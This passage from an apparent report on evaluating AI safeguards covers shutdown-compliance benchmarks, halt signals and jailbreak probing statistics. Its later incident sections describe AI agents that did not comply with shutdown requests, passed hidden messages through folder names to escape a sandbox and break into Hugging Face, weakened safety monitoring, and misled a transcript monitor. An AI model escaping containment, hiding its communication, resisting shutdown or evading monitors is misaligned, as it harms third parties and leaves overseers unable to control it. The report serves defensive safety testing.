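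The best signal, AutoGuard, is a text that an automated search selected from 100 candidates. It halted 98 percent of runs in one configuration and 83 percent in another. These two figures come from different models in different kinds of agent, so they do not isolate the effect of the model. The full results allow a fairer comparison. Except in the no-signal column, the percentages exclude runs in which the model refused before reaching the signal.

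| Model | Stopped with no signal | Text-only agent | Agent that also sees images | Agent under orders to ignore halt signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62% | 83% | 91% | 19% |
| Grok-4.3 | 7% | 74% | 98% | 32% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 40% | 48% | 65% | 13% |
| Gemma4-31B | under 1% | 22% | 26% | 1% |

In the text-only agent, the same words halted 83 percent of runs with GPT-5.2 and 22 percent with Gemma4. Changing the agent's instructions had an even larger effect than changing the model.

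The no-signal column shows how often each model stopped on its own. In the text-only agent, GPT-5.2 stopped at some point in 62 percent of runs without a signal and 88 percent with one. Grok-4.3 went from 7 percent to 77 percent, so the signal appears to have had a much larger effect on Grok-4.3. These gains are rough because Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once. With a different signal that hardly worked, 58 percent of GPT-5.2's text-only runs continued to the end, compared with 38 percent without a signal.

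AutoGuard also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. GPT-5.2 completed 79 percent of 250 harmless tasks without a signal and 22 percent with AutoGuard on the page. A hand-written halt command cut the completion rate to under 1 percent.

A certifier could not give a single coverage figure for AutoGuard alone, because its results in the table range from 1 to 98 percent. A certificate would have to name the model, the type of agent and its instructions, and it would lapse when any of them changed. Any kill switch that works by asking a model to stop depends on the model in the same way. ShutdownMod's signed requests had the same wording for every model on Terminal-Bench, but the stopping rate still ranged from 72 to almost 100 percent.

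The two benchmarks also reward opposite behavior. KILLBENCH counts obeying a stop order found on a web page as a success, while ShutdownMod's planted-order test counts obeying an order found in a file as a failure. Training agents to ignore instructions from untrusted pages protects them from attackers, but it will probably also make signals like AutoGuard less effective.

### Work that continues after the agent stops

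An agent that stops at once may still leave work running. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) lists tasks the agent has passed to other agents, actions it has scheduled for later and programs it has started that now run independently. Saved instructions, shared memory and changed settings can also keep affecting other agents and programs. Stopping an agent may even start new work if another program is set to act when it no longer receives the agent's regular signal.

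Lu therefore recommends a coordinated shutdown. The system records everything each agent starts or delegates, along with the permissions involved, and the agents cannot alter this record. When someone orders a stop, a controller uses the record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. The order of these steps can matter, because a program that reacts to the agent's silence has to be off before the agent stops. The controller can reach only what is still under the operator's control, so it cannot recall data that has already left.

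ShutdownMod does not test any of this. A model passes by replying that it will stop, and Biyani and colleagues say such a reply does not establish a lasting shutdown. In Khan's tests, a framework's own report of a cancellation was also unreliable. Lu proposes an independent verifier that judges a control by evidence neither the agent nor the control can change. To check a network block, for example, the verifier would examine separately collected traffic records for a test connection. It would check again whenever a change to the environment could affect the block.

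Commercial products need the same kind of check. MuleSoft says an order from its Agent Kill Switch stays in effect even if the agent tries to evade it, Axios reported. A customer could test this claim by checking the logs of the databases and services the agent used for any activity after the order, instead of relying on the product's own status message.

### How far the results apply outside the trial

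If models behave better when they recognize a test, shutdown trials will make them look safer than they are. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each ShutdownMod transcript was to come from an evaluation, but nobody measured whether the agents themselves recognized the test. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for the developer sessions. A reference set of transcripts from real use averaged 0.81 with the same judges, so the developer sessions looked about as natural as real ones. Before the shutdown exchange, the developer sessions had averaged only 0.43, which suggests that the exchange itself looked artificial.

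Test recognition cannot fully explain good results, because Terminal-Bench was the easiest of the three settings to identify as a test and had the highest non-compliance. But the settings also differed in their tasks, reply formats and scoring, so the comparison cannot show how much recognition matters.

The agents also had little to lose, since complying meant only leaving unfinished a programming task they had been assigned. ShutdownMod did not test a model that had acquired its own goals during training, which might resist more strongly. The trial also began when the shutdown request arrived, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would have scored perfectly. The trial therefore covers only one part of Thornley's definition.

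Grok had no non-compliant replies among about 3,000 in the developer sessions, but those replies came from only 50 sessions. If the replies were independent, the formula for failure-free tests would put Grok's true non-compliance rate below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If all the replies within a session tend to have the same outcome, the evidence is closer to 50 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 6 percent.

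Results may not carry over to the next model either, even one from the same developer. Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models the plain, unsigned instruction to stop during 50 SWE-bench tasks. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to comply in 44 percent of the tasks, while the company's Opus 5 and Fable 5 complied every time. Smaller differences may be due to chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to comply in 8 percent of runs in this comparison and in 18 percent of another 50 runs with the same instruction. A developer who relies on models stopping when asked therefore has to repeat the trial for each new model, with enough runs to tell a real change from noise. Because ShutdownMod works on existing recordings, the developer can use new ones each time, which makes it less likely that the model saw the test during training.

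## Adversarial probing of guardrails

Attackers can keep trying inputs until one gets past a guardrail. Engineers prepare for this with adversarial probing, in which people or programs search for inputs that the guardrail misses. Most of this work concerns jailbreaks, inputs that get an AI model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. A single universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a subject, such as chemical weapons.

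A method that takes less work is to run the guardrail on a fixed test set, a stored collection of requests, and count its mistakes. But the score describes only those requests, and attackers can use others, so it can't be used to work out how long a successful attack takes to find. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a guardrail made of two classifiers, which check the inputs and outputs of Anthropic's Claude models. On a fixed set of jailbreak attempts, the guarded model blocked 95 percent, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later had testers attack a system of the same design. In 695,000 attempts, the testers found 13 serious failures. Four of these were universal jailbreaks, which took 27 hours each to find on average.

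Fixed sets also go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, gives results on a stored set of prompts that attacking programs had written to defeat OpenAI's older models. Older models do badly on such a set because the prompts were written to defeat them, and a new model's high score partly reflects its resistance to old attacks. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of the model's training, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

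### What happens over many attempts

Suppose a guardrail misses 1 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it blocks 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the attacker has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

To keep the chance of at least one attempt in 100 getting through at 1 percent, a guardrail can miss only about 1 attempt in 10,000. Testers can make far more than 100 attempts. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used a program to send thousands of prompts to an AI system that had refused a dangerous request, and that the system eventually gave a detailed answer.

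Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower than 63 percent. The 1 percent might come from one request in a hundred that always gets through, while the other 99 never do. Repeating a blocked request would then be useless, but anyone who found the one that works could use it every time and share it. Attackers also learn from refusals, which raises their chances on later attempts.

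OpenAI's figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, show errors in both directions. The middle column below applies the formula to the single-attempt results. The last column comes from a separate test with 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan, a security testing company.

| Model | Single attacks resisted in OpenAI's own test | Predicted success within 15 attempts | Measured success within 15 attempts |
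|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.23% | 44% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% | 3% | 8.5% |

The prediction is too high for the older model and too low for the newer one. The two tests used different attacks, which probably explains much of the gap. But if a company published only the single-attempt score, its customers would be left to make the same bad prediction.

### How testers design a probing exercise

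The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps to developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must withstand.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control who can use the system and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence by attacking the safeguards, together or one by one, and have outsiders do some of this work or review it.
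4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.

RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing* describes a scoring procedure from the evaluation company Galtea. Testers define what the system may and may not do, sort each input as in or out of scope, judge the response and assign a score. Sorting the inputs matters because a guardrail that refused everything would look perfect if testers only sent it harmful requests.

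OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a nonprofit that works on software security, tells testers to confirm that each control works under normal conditions before they attack it. Otherwise, if a company had forgotten to switch on its output filter, every attack would succeed and the testers might conclude that the filter was weak. OWASP also tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, to run each attack several times and report how often it succeeds, and to test again after any repair.

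Adversarial testing also requires deciding how much the testers may know. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues say in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) that testers should have at least the information and resources of the attackers the developer is worried about. Anthropic went further in its 2025 exercise by describing the system's architecture to the testers and, for most of the program, telling them which of their answers had passed grading before they tried again.

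Payment affects how hard testers try. Clymer and colleagues want developers to pay testers large sums for success and to choose testers who own no shares in the company. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak and paid out $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent about 4,720 hours, so they earned about $20 an hour on average, which is low pay for specialist work. An answer also qualified for payment if it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so testers had little reason to look for a stronger jailbreak.

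"No universal jailbreak found" can mean different things because testers define success differently. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, a universal jailbreak had to elicit answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, requires success on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in a subject. Results also depend on which questions are chosen. In the 2025 exercise, only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question that met the half-detail standard, while more than 30 contained one for the easiest.

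Grading can be the weakest part of adversarial probing. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers had mainly exploited the automatic grading, and that the scores greatly overstated how useful many high-scoring answers would have been to a criminal. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that testers should work from clear safety specifications for the product, which would at least give graders a definite standard.

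### Testing the filter alone or the whole chain

A harmful request usually has to pass several barriers. The user needs an account, a filter checks the request, the model may refuse, and another filter checks the answer. The company may also ban users who keep trying.

OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests of Astra without the filters used in production. On one set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). These figures help in judging the model's training, but they do not show how many requests would succeed against the full product. OWASP recommends sending attacks through the same interface that customers use, with every filter in place.

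Sharma and colleagues used a sample of their testers' prompts to measure what each layer added. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's.

| Safeguards in place | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Model trained to refuse | 14% |
| Trained model and input filter | 2% |
| Trained model, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

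Even the unprotected model gave few useful answers, probably because testers had disguised their requests so heavily that the meaning changed. The classifiers accounted for most of the protection, which is some reason to test them separately.

The same exercise also gave a good reason to test guardrails together with the software around them. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had detected the harmful content. A mistake in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier flagged the content. A test of the classifier alone would have counted this as a successful detection.

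Account bans are hard to include in a test because a banned tester cannot continue. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving accounts open during the main exercise, telling testers when they would have been banned, and adding a time penalty to their results. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which sets the size of the penalty. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that safeguards are tested separately like this because testing them all at once is often too difficult.

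Bans can matter as much as the filter. Suppose the filter misses 1 percent of attempts, and each blocked attempt has a 5 percent chance of leading to a ban. An attacker's chance of getting through before losing the account is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17 percent, compared with 63 percent for someone who can make 100 attempts without risking a ban. An attacker who can easily open new accounts regains most of that difference.

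Some guardrails are better tested without the model. If a rule limits which tools an agent may use, OWASP recommends sending forbidden requests directly to the software that enforces the rule. The model might never make those requests during a test, but the rule must still block them.

### What testers found in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's first large exercise in probing its guardrails is now mainly of historical interest. The company invited 405 people, and the roughly 183 who took an active part submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten target questions at the half-detail standard. But the prototype under test would have refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product.

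Cunningham and colleagues later tested four more practical systems. The second replaced the input and output classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. The last two used a first check that takes little compute to decide which conversations need a check that takes more. The researchers counted a failure as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

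| System | Model it protected | Attempts | High-risk failures | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Combined classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk failure, which took 30 hours to find. Its failure rate, about 1 in 200,000 attempts, was the lowest of the four systems. But a rate based on one failure is very uncertain. Even if the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 36,000, which is worse than the measured rate for the oldest system. The evidence that the newest system is the strongest is therefore suggestive at best.

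The two-stage system shows how much a result depends on who does the testing. Testers in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The effort required had grown, though. Its experts needed 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to break those of a model released six months later. The protection was also narrow. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this kind of testing, described a model that took about 5 hours to break on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful ones.

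In 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reported. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran automatic searches for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of computing time measured in Nvidia A100 chips, or 80 years on a single chip.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between developers. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from known building blocks, and experts guided the assembly of another 500.

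| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) provides the lower limit for the last two models. Expert guidance raised the success rate against Grok from 6 to 77 percent, and against Gemini from 2 to 46 percent. Random attacks did best in largely the same subjects as the experts. A fixed set of attacks may therefore show fairly well which safeguards are weakest, but badly underestimate how weak they are.

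As with any failure-free test, finding no successful attacks does not prove that none exist. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. If the 1,000 random attacks were a fair sample, zero successes would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 0.3 percent of combinations work, which could still mean 300,000 jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive.

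Testers also attack the monitors that watch for misbehavior by the AI itself. Axios reported that METR, a research nonprofit, found several previously unknown weaknesses in three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's system.

### Wrongful refusals

A guardrail activates falsely when it refuses a request it should allow. Developers can usually reduce misses by making the guardrail stricter, so a low miss rate means little without the same version's rate of wrongful refusals.

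In Anthropic's 2025 results, the thousands of hours of testing and the low refusal rates came from different versions of the classifiers. The testers worked on a version that refused about 44 percent of traffic. After that large exercise, the company retrained its classifiers with more examples of harmless requests and adjusted their thresholds. Refusals fell to 1.74 percent under the same rules about forbidden content. A version that covered only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusals of the model alone. The improved classifiers did better on a sample of the testers' old prompts, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be representative because nobody had tried to break the new version specifically.

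The 2026 production version did have both measurements. Its refusal rate of 0.05 percent, or about 500 refusals per million requests, comes from a month of judging real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those refusals were presumably correct. The average understates the effect on chemists, who ask far more questions that resemble forbidden ones than most people do. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in wrongful refusals for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic.

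When OpenAI released Astra, it warned that its safeguards would at first cause more friction than the company ultimately wanted, and that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

### A new model behind an old guardrail

A guardrail's coverage can shift when the system behind it changes, as the driving simulations showed for safety monitors. With language models, this can happen in at least three ways.

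A new model may refuse more or fewer of the requests that the filter misses. In OpenAI's cybersecurity test of the models on their own, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41 percent of jailbreaks and Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent. If both models used the same filter, and the filter's misses were unrelated to the model's, almost five times as many attacks would get through with Sol, the older model, even though the filter's own score would be the same.

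A more capable model may also be able to interpret disguised requests that a weaker filter cannot. The UK AI Security Institute warns that better models can become easier to attack for this reason unless their defenses also improve. In data from a public competition, it found almost no relationship between a model's ability and its resistance to attack. Ability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance.

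Finally, each attack that guardrails miss may do more harm as models become more capable. Disguising a request tends to make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks of a kind that had evaded the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32 percent under one attack and 49 percent under the other. A stronger model might lose less of its ability, so an attacker would get better help from the same attack.

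Few studies have directly measured the effect of changing the model. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older model and none on the newer one. In the other four subjects, they produced a similar number or more on the newer model. The developer may have changed the guardrails as well as the model, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their classifiers with different Claude models, but they think this made little difference because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

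Anthropic's production version could not guard a new model unchanged. Its first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers inside the guarded model as it writes. The probe selects about 5.5 percent of conversations for a closer look and contributes slightly more than half of the final score for those. Engineers would have to train and test the probe again for another model, because that model's internal numbers would be different. The production version costs about one-fortieth as much to run as the combined classifier, which makes it the cheapest strong guardrail in these tests, but it is also the hardest to separate from its model.

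### Layers and quick repair

Many developers would reply that this attention to pass rates is misplaced. They would say that every guardrail fails sometimes, so it matters more that another layer catches the failure and that the company fixes the gap before anyone can do much with it. The UK AI Security Institute's results give this view some support. The institute links the progress in biological safeguards to additional layers and to faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks.

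Layers help most when they fail on different requests, for the same reason that two protection channels do. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's judgments were less correlated with a separate classifier's than two such classifiers' judgments were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run.

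Repairs have to be quick compared with the time an attacker needs to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours and promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. In their illustrative simulation, the risk took three months to become unacceptable after a universal jailbreak appeared, because the attackers needed a long time to carry out their plans. A one-month deadline would be too slow for an attack that takes a few days. The promise would also be useless for a model whose weights (the numbers set by training) are public, since the developer cannot repair copies on other people's computers.

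The developer must also learn about the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue for as long as the model is in use, with rewards for people who report jailbreaks and a budget for buying them on black markets. RAND also mentions the precaution of releasing a new version to a small group of users first.

After repairing a guardrail, OpenAI reruns known jailbreaks to check that old gaps stay closed. Like any other repaired program, the guardrail also needs a fresh search for gaps. After the UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times. A configuration problem prevented the institute from confirming that the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

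## Incidents in which the safety mechanism and the system interacted

Accidents can combine conditions that experimenters didn't think of when they chose which faults, requests and attacks to test. Investigators often reconstruct minute by minute how a safety mechanism behaved during an accident. In several well-documented cases, the mechanism failed or did harm because of the state of the controlled system.

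### Chernobyl, 1986

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine had an emergency shutdown button that sent neutron-absorbing rods down into the core. On April 26, 1986, pressing it probably helped destroy the reactor. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives a detailed account and reprints the findings of a Soviet commission.

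Most of the rods had a section of graphite hanging below them. When such a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the chain reaction in the lower part of the core sped up at first. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

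The danger depended on the state of the reactor. That night, operators had withdrawn almost all the rods. The rest had the combined effect of about 8 standard rods, but the rules required at least 15. An operator pressed the button at 1:23:40 a.m., and alarms for a rapid power rise came three seconds later. The advisory group calls the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" but says that nobody knows for certain what started the surge. The reactor had other design faults that could have destroyed it.

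The accident happened during a test of a different safety function. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine could drive the cooling pumps while it slowed down after a loss of power. The Soviet commission thought they should have tested this before Unit 4 went into service in December 1983.

Joint testing did reveal the problem with the rods. In late 1983, engineers measured the effect during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl Unit 4 itself. The chief designer told other plants that there would be limits on withdrawing rods, but nobody imposed them. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. One of the designer's proposals would have let operators fully withdraw at most 150 of the 211 rods, but the commission found that even this would not have removed the effect.

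The reactor had also changed since those tests. Extra steam in the cooling water slowed the chain reaction when the fuel was fresh, but sped it up with the partly used fuel of 1986, so a small rise in power could produce more steam and raise the power further. As a result, measurements made at start-up in 1983 no longer showed how much damage the rods could do, even though the rods had not changed.

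Operators had blocked a second automatic shutdown, which would have been triggered when the turbine stopped. In 1992, the advisory group concluded that this shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner. The group had said in its original 1986 report that the shutdown would have saved the reactor.

### Uber, 2018

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had installed its own experimental driving system in the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

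The Volvo in Uber's fatal self-driving crash came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but neither was active at the time, as the investigators' *Vehicle Automation Report* states. Uber had turned off the braking system because the system's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

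Uber's software could also recognize an emergency, and 1.3 seconds before the impact it determined that the car needed to brake hard. But Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to avoid erratic behavior, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). It relied on the human driver to intervene, and the driver did not prevent the crash. An engineer quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* estimated that braking for those 1.3 seconds could have slowed the car from 43 to 24 miles per hour. That would have removed more than two-thirds of its kinetic energy.

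Volvo's brakes could have performed well and Uber's software could have identified the emergency in separate tests, but the assembled car had no automatic emergency braking. Driving the car at a dummy on a closed track, with the human driver told not to react, would have shown this immediately, but Uber's engineers already knew it because they had chosen the settings.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian, who was walking a bicycle across the road, about six seconds before the impact, but the driving software kept reclassifying her. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict the collision, IEEE Spectrum reported. A test with someone pushing a bicycle across the road would plausibly have exposed the delay and how little time it would leave the human driver.

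Uber disabled the braking out of concern about false activations, which are a hazard in traffic. But a safety mechanism provides no coverage if engineers switch it off because it interferes with the controlled system, however well it performed in its own tests.

### Cruise, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that it then wrongly classified the accident as a side impact and began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet.

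The pullover was a fail-safe meant to take the car out of traffic after a collision. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent traced the decision to pull over to three errors. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Exponent's work was part of a review by a law firm that Cruise had hired, so it is less independent than the Uber investigation.

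Testers checking the pullover alone would confirm that the car finds a place at the roadside and gets there without hitting anything. The maneuver could pass every time, because the fault was in the information that triggered it. Joint testing would have revealed the danger if someone had thought to put a dummy under the car. Fault injection might have revealed it even if nobody had thought of that scenario. Testers could have given the software a wrong collision type, or deleted a pedestrian from its record just after an impact, and watched whether anything stopped the car from moving off.

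Krisher (2023) reported that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they are in similar cases. The car still has to recognize such a case, which it failed to do in San Francisco. The change also makes a car more likely to stop in a traffic lane, which may not be safe.

### The break-in at Hugging Face, 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, so it depended on a sandbox to contain them. Agents in the sandbox could not contact the internet directly and got software from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran internally.

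Artifactory gave agents a way around their isolation, because they could create folders in it and use the folder names to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. Testing one sandbox at a time could not have revealed this, because the messaging depended on many agents sharing the service.

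OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What the agents did | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | An internal team noticed at about this time |
| June 27 | Set off an alarm by scanning the internal network | Staff traced it to the tests and advised that stopping was not required |
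| July 4–5 | Overloaded Artifactory after gaining administrator access | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and fixed known flaws |
| July 7 | | Resumed the tests |
| July 8 | Began reaching the internet through a different flaw | None |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | None |
| July 19 | | Detected suspicious activity, with containment the next day |

From May onward, OpenAI was in effect testing its sandbox and its agents together, and the sandbox was failing the tests. The repair in early July fixed the flaws staff had found. Testing the repaired sandbox with the same agents on a network with no physical link to the internet would plausibly have exposed the new flaw, because the agents needed only about a day to find it. But the test would have had to be large. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a few had to find a way out for the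 others to benefit.

The faulty sandbox may also have changed the agents. OpenAI had trained the internal research model behind most of the attack during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet access existed, so the model could have learned to look for such routes. A sandbox test with a model trained elsewhere might therefore have given a better result.

The public evidence about the safeguards comes mainly from OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in METR's investigation, writes in a summary that the investigation did not assess how effective the safeguards were. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

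### OpenAI's new response rule

On June 27, the tests continued because nobody saw a need to stop them. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted after the break-in, staff would have had to pause the tests unless they could show that the alarm was false.

The rule might not have stopped the tests in June. Responders that day worked quickly enough to trace the network scan to its actual source, an authorized evaluation, and a responder could honestly call that a false alarm. The rule's effect therefore depends on how OpenAI defines "false". A drill could test this by presenting staff with real misbehavior that has an innocent-looking source.

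According to Axios, OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If so, a 30-minute limit would have left plenty of time. But OpenAI had already studied this incident while improving its monitoring, so the claim is weak evidence of how the monitoring would perform in the next one. Monitoring also has to withstand the agents' actions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which agents carrying out routine instructions had weakened its safety monitoring.

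OpenAI's longer-term goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. That would remove the half-hour wait, but also the person who can recognize a false alarm before work stops. OpenAI would then need to measure how often the shutdown activates falsely on its own agents, because a shutdown that often interrupts legitimate research might be disabled, as Uber's emergency braking was.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests, 2026

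The break-in led Anthropic to check its own records, which showed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during four cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026.

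A short script that tried to open a public web page from inside the exercise would have found the open connection in seconds. This check needs no AI model and no knowledge of how one might behave, so the defenders of separate testing are right in this case.

In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable, so it could not finish the exercise. It tried to end the task with the command provided, but a separate misconfiguration kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times over the rest of the run, but it also searched for other routes and broke into a third party's machine. A test of the model's willingness to stop would have given a good result without revealing the fault, but running the command once in the finished test environment would have revealed it.

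The behavior of Claude Mythos 5 was harder to foresee. Because it had been told it had no internet access, it treated the real internet as an elaborate simulation. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, which classified 79 percent of it as probably coming from real systems. During the exercise, the model had clearly recognized such evidence after only about 1 percent of its actions.

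The same reasoning also misled a monitor. Anthropic ran two of its safety monitors on the records of three incidents. One is part of the programming tool Claude Code and can block an action before it happens. The other reviews transcripts afterward.

| Model in the incident | Actions the blocking monitor would have stopped | Result from the reviewing monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so probably a miss |
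| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught the incident, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

The blocking monitor did best on the incident that the reviewing monitor would have missed. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the reviewing monitor treated this claim as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the record, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1 percent to about 50 percent. Engineers had to test the reviewing monitor with Mythos 5 to find this problem, because a test on transcripts from Opus 4.7 alone would have suggested that the monitor worked.

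Before releasing the model, Anthropic had not run a test that combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. When it built a simulated exercise of this kind after the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5. Joint testing with the right exercise would therefore very probably have revealed the behavior. The figures may overstate how often it would occur elsewhere, because an automated tester was trying to provoke it.

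Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. Such an instruction can therefore pass a short test and lose much of its effect a few steps later.

### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

One incident is enough to refute a claim that a mechanism and a system cannot interact in a certain way. To learn how often they do, engineers also need to know the number of demands, meaning the occasions on which the mechanism needed to act. Suppose a company reports five cases in which its monitor failed to stop an agent. The monitor's coverage was 50 percent if there were 10 demands, but 99.95 percent if there were 10,000.

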